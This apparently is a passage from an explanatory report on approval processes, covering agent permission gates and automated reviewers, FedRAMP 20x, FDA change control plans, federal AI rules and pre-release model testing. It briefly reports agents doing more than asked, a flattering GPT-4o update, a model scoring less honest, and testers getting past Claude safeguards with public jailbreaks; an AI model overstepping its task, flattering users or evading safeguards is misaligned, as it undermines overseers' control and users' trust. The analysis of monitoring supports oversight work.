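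Sandboxes also reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut requests in Claude Code by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and users still need to read the remaining requests, which are likely to be the riskier ones.

Many current agents still make users choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they cannot inspect, according to an analysis of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The paper tests another option, in which users write their own rules. Rules can prevent repeated questions, but a permission that made sense for an earlier task may not suit the current one.

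Ali and colleagues want companies to measure how well their reviewers work instead of assuming that having a human reviewer makes a system safe. A company would plant known defects among ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers caught. This is cheap, and it would show when a team has become too busy or tired to review well. It would also give operators the catch rate they need to decide whether review is worth the delay.

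### When automation is safer than hurried review

Automatic approval is probably safer for frequent actions that are easy to undo. Software does not tire after 50 requests, and a mistaken approval does little harm if a programmer can restore the old version. Companies can make more actions reversible by keeping backups, using sandboxes and briefly delaying changes, as Meta does with bots. Anthropic concedes that its gate may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its experiment measured how paid testers behave, so it cannot show how the gate compares with an expert who has time to think.

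Automation is less safe when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this can happen when one family of models both writes and reviews code. If b is the chance that the writer makes a mistake on a given task, and t is the chance that the checker misses it, the share of tasks that end with an undetected mistake is

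$$P_{\text{esc}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

E is the average over all tasks. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the writer and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose each fails 10% of the time on average. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. But if each fails on 40% of the hardest fifth of tasks and 2.5% of the rest, each still fails 10% of the time on average, but about 3.3% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. A company that tested the two separately and assumed their failures were unrelated would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

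Ghanem cites evidence that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, though nobody has yet measured the effect across writing, defending and attacking software together. Using another company's model as the checker helps only partly, because both models may have learned from the same public code. Ordinary tests and mathematical proofs are more independent, at least for the faults they cover. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found.

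A human reviewer is not automatically an independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers rejected 6 of those, or 5%. Testers rejected 14% of dangerous commands overall, so they were more likely to miss a command that the classifier had also missed. Reviewers who see the software's verdict first may adopt it, so they should form their own view before reading it.

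Rare but severe harm is the strongest reason to keep a careful person involved. If a mistake would cost $10 million and a delay $50, the rule p × H > C stops any action with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing the mistake. A score based on a few thousand examples cannot reliably separate a risk of 1 in 200,000 from one of 1 in 20,000. Always sending such actions to a person is safer, if there are few enough for the person to have time for each one. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

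Checking one action at a time also misses harm that builds up. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several people said agents had done more than asked without exceeding their permissions. An automated gate can repeat one bad decision thousands of times a day, far more often than a single reviewer could. Daily caps limit this damage even when nobody has noticed the error. Meta has a separate cap for each set of instructions its coding agent follows.

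Speed matters most when an attack or a fault is already under way. Ghanem's criteria for letting software act alone include urgency, the size of the consequences, whether someone can undo or verify the action, and whether an attacker might interfere. Pausing an agent is usually easier to undo than approving its action, so a company can let software stop a suspicious action immediately and have a person decide whether to resume it. Hospitals and power stations need more caution, because an unnecessary stop there could hurt someone.

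## Government approval made faster

Government approval can take months or years, and several public bodies have tried to speed it up much as software companies do. They ask for automatically updated evidence, agree in advance which changes a company can make alone, and have staff review only what falls outside those limits. The United States has taken this furthest with cloud software and medical devices. Government checks on AI models before release are newer, and some cannot stop a release.

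### Cloud software for US agencies

Before a US agency uses a cloud service, such as online email or a chatbot, it has to decide whether its data would be safe there. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews a service's security once so that other agencies can rely on the result.

On the traditional route (Rev5), the provider writes hundreds or thousands of pages on how it meets a long list of security controls. It also hires an independent assessor and finds an agency willing to sponsor it. FedRAMP's security director said in FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) that many providers got stuck looking for a sponsor. The process often took more than a year. FedRAMP authorised fewer than 350 services in the ten years to mid-2024, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

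FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, removes the need for a sponsor and replaces much of the writing with automated checks. A provider used to describe in prose how it installs security updates. Under 20x, the provider's software inspects its systems and reports the results as data that other software can read. Each check supports a "Key Security Indicator". Secureframe, which took part in the pilot, gives two examples in *Announcing FedRAMP 20x Moderate Authorization*: automatically keeping systems in their intended state and restricting who can read the activity logs. The programme aims to automate checks for more than 80% of its requirements, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026).

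Automated checks can also find faults sooner. If a fault appears at a random time and the provider checks every T days, the fault goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. That is about six months with a yearly assessment and 12 hours with a daily check. This helps only with faults that the checks look for.

People still judge the quality of the checks. In the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks and the provider had clearly defined what counted as a failure. FedRAMP staff then decide whether to certify the service, and each agency decides whether to use it for a particular job. Since February 2026, certified providers have been able to notify FedRAMP of a significant change instead of asking for approval, according to FedRAMP's announcement.

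### How much time 20x saves

In the first pilot, 26 providers submitted complete packages between 30 May and 18 August 2025. That was more services than FedRAMP's former approval board had processed in its last four years, according to FedRAMP (2025). The first authorisations came in late July, less than two months after submissions opened.

But FedRAMP finished only 13 reviews in the four months to the end of September, because it had not expected so much demand. That is about three a month, roughly the average rate in the ten years to mid-2024, though the comparison is a little unfair because staff were trying out a new process. A government shutdown then stopped FedRAMP's meetings with providers for six weeks. Producing evidence faster does not help much until reviewers have time to judge it.

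The second pilot covered services that handle more sensitive data. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and authorised the first three services on 6 March 2026, more than 15 weeks after the pilot opened. Those three providers had each received five to six hours of help from FedRAMP's leaders before submitting. FedRAMP had authorised six more services by 27 April.

By early November 2026, about 34 products had some form of 20x certification, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Seven had the new entry-level Class A. Twelve had pilot certificates for Class B, the old "low" level, and about 14 had them for Class C, the old "moderate" level. Only Perplexity, an AI search company, had a full Class C certificate under the 2026 rules. Nearly 100 more products were in the queue, and none had reached Class D, the level for the most sensitive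 systems.

Automation explains only part of the reduction in approval times. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it also cut the final review on the old route to under 30 days after moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog. The year or more that Rev5 used to take also included finding a sponsor, which 20x no longer requires.

Agencies have been slower to adapt. In May 2026 most had not yet reviewed a 20x package. FedRAMP said in November that agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but admitted it lacked the data to show this. Agencies will soon have little choice, because the 2026 rules become mandatory in January 2027. Mondaq's *Time For A Change* reports that new Rev5 applications end in June 2027 and existing Rev5 authorisations expire at the end of 2028.

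### Continuous authorisation at the Defense Department

The US Defense Department uses a similar idea for software that its own teams build. Normally an official signs an authorisation to operate that lasts up to three years, and a major change can trigger a new review. Since 2022, teams have been able to apply for continuous authorisation instead. A team has to show that it constantly monitors its security controls, can respond to attacks as they happen, and builds software through an approved pipeline of automated tests.

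The official therefore approves the team and its pipeline rather than each new version. Software that passes the tests can go live the same day, and the authorisation lasts as long as monitoring shows an acceptable level of risk.

| | Traditional FedRAMP | FedRAMP 20x | Continuous authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | A written package | Automated checks, reported as data | Live monitoring and pipeline tests |
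| Time to first approval | Often over a year | Under two months for the fastest in the first pilot | No public average |
| Number approved | Fewer than 350 in ten years | About 34 by November 2026, mostly in pilots | No public count |
| What people decide | Whether the package meets each control | Whether the checks are adequate, and whether to certify | Whether to trust the team and its pipeline |
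| Later changes | Significant ones traditionally needed approval | The provider can give notice | Go live if they pass the tests |

Continuous authorisation gives a team more freedom than 20x gives a provider, and it depends more on the team staying competent. If the best engineers leave, the pipeline may keep passing software long after the team has stopped understanding what its tests miss. An official who looks only at the dashboard could easily overlook this.

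### Medical devices that change after approval

Makers of AI medical devices want to keep retraining them, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, listing the changes it intends to make. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission.

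The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* describes a plan in which the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker must then follow the plan exactly. A change that is not in the plan, or that fails the plan's tests, needs a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). In 2024, only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

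Beacon Biosignals' SleepStageML, for example, has an unusually specific plan. The software reads a recording of a patient's brain activity and labels each 30 seconds as waking or one of four stages of sleep, which a clinician then reviews. The FDA (2024) cleared the software in March 2024 after considering a test on recordings from 100 patients. Three experts labelled each recording separately, and the software agreed with the majority 84% of the time.

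The plan permits Beacon to change four components:

- the model itself, by retraining it on new data or with a new design, within limits on its size and type
- the processing that cleans up the signals before the model sees them
- the method for turning the model's probabilities into sleep stages
- the check that rejects recordings too poor to analyse

After any of these changes, Beacon must repeat all its software tests. The new version must also be "non-inferior" (not worse by more than an agreed margin) to both the original version and an older competing product at recognising each stage. This applies to full nights, two-hour segments and recordings with the minimum number of sensors. If Beacon changes the quality check, the new version may reject only a limited number of usable recordings, so the company can't improve its score by excluding the hard cases.

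To stop the software from getting slowly worse, the plan also requires each new version's overall agreement to be non-inferior to that of the best version ever released, so the total loss can never exceed the margin. If Beacon compared each version only with the one before, and the margin were 2 percentage points, ten updates could all pass and still lose up to 20 points in total. The published summary does not give Beacon's actual margin.

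The clearance covers adults in a clinical setting, so a version for children or for recordings made at home would fall outside the plan. A version that diagnosed sleep apnoea or worked without a clinician's review would also fall outside it. Beacon would have to go back to the FDA for each of these, however well the software performed.

### An update made under a plan

Imvaria has already used its plan for Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for signs of a serious lung disease. The FDA (2025) allowed the company to change the model's design, add training data and add other information about the patient. Version 2 uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan.

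In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6% of those with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The results met the plan's requirement to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points. The improvement was too small to be statistically significant. It amounted to three more correct diagnoses among the 83 patients with the disease.

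A margin of 10 points is generous for a device that finds 41% of cases, since it could allow the true rate to fall to almost 31%. Reusing the same patients makes two versions easy to compare, but if Imvaria tests many updates on these 300 people and releases the ones that score best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. A plan could require new test patients after a certain number of updates.

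The plan took time to approve. The FDA (2024) received the original application for Fibresolve in June 2022 and authorised the device in January 2024, about 18 months later. According to the FDA (2025) database, reviewing the version with a plan took another 130 days. The plan saves time later, when the maker can release an update without another review. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that it is still hard to tell whether the plans are delivering the promised efficiency.

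### AI used by the US government

When a federal agency uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit or whom to investigate, the agency largely approves that use itself. A 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covers "high-impact" AI, which Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

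Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its purpose, expected benefits and performance in writing. The agency must also train the staff who oversee the system and let people affected by its decisions appeal. If the agency finds that a system does not comply, it must stop or pause its use, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document compliance.

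An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency then reports the waiver to OMB and publishes it with a justification. This is a sensible design for exceptions because it lets urgent work continue and leaves a record, but OMB does not have to approve the waiver first.

Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI, which outsiders can check. FedScoop found in 2026 that the Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. The agency had also stopped classifying a records-management system as high-impact, and the Department of Energy had reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses.

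These reclassifications may be correct, since a records system may not make decisions about anyone. But reclassifying a system removes the testing requirement without a waiver, so an agency that reclassified everything would look fully compliant, with no waivers or violations to report. Readers of the inventories should therefore check which systems left the high-impact list, and why, before counting waivers. It would help if agencies had to publish a reason for each reclassification, as they do for waivers.

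### AI models before release

China has the clearest approval gate for publicly available AI models. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching the service. Officials test the service themselves, and the process can take months.

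Under the technical standard issued in 2024, a service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Much of the testing concerns political content, but the standard also covers discrimination, privacy and other harms.

China also has a faster route. An app that only connects to an already approved model can register with a local office instead of making a full filing. By the end of March 2025, the national regulator had accepted 346 filings and local offices had registered another 159 services. Registration saves officials from repeating the same tests, though an app can add new risks by giving an approved model new tools.

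The British and American governments rely mostly on voluntary testing. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some frontier models before release if the developers agree. They can warn a company, but they cannot make it delay a release. In late 2024 they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team used publicly known jailbreaks to get past most of the safeguards it tested. The institutes published these results about four weeks after the model went on sale.

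In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission but do not need its permission to release them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

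| Check | Must the developer wait for approval? | Can the government stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Yes, in practice, before a public launch in China | Yes |
| UK and US institutes | No | No, the institutes can only advise |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the Commission would have to act between the developer's notification and the release, a period that may last only a few weeks. The US government stopped Mythos 5 quickly with an export control order, but an improvised order leaves a developer much less sure of what it has to do to get approval.

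### Whether speed weakened the checks

Nobody seems to have published a good test of whether the faster routes miss more problems. FedRAMP has not compared security failures among 20x and Rev5 products, and 20x is too new for such a comparison to mean much. The most worrying sign so far is that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply to test, so two assessors could approve the same service after very different amounts of work.

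Slow approval did not guarantee security either. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, although Microsoft's cloud email had been through FedRAMP's traditional process. A government review board later recommended that FedRAMP be able to call special reviews of services it had already authorised. FedRAMP could test the automated checks in 20x by also putting a random sample of 20x services through a full manual assessment and counting the serious faults the checks had missed.

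The evidence on medical devices is also incomplete. Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices at least once, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls are a reason to worry about the original review, but they do not show whether updates made under a plan are more dangerous. Public documents often lack the details needed to find out. In 2024, fewer than half of the FDA's summaries of AI devices included the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients tested, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an update works equally well for everyone.

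Approving changes in advance would be harder for a frontier model than for SleepStageML, which sorts sleep into five categories and has tests that cover nearly everything it does. A general-purpose model can gain an ability that nobody thought to test. A rule that no update may be worse than the best earlier version could still catch some failures. It would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which scored as less honest than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, but not the flattering update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for flattery. A regulator that approved updates this way would still need people who could halt an update that seemed wrong, even if it had passed every test.
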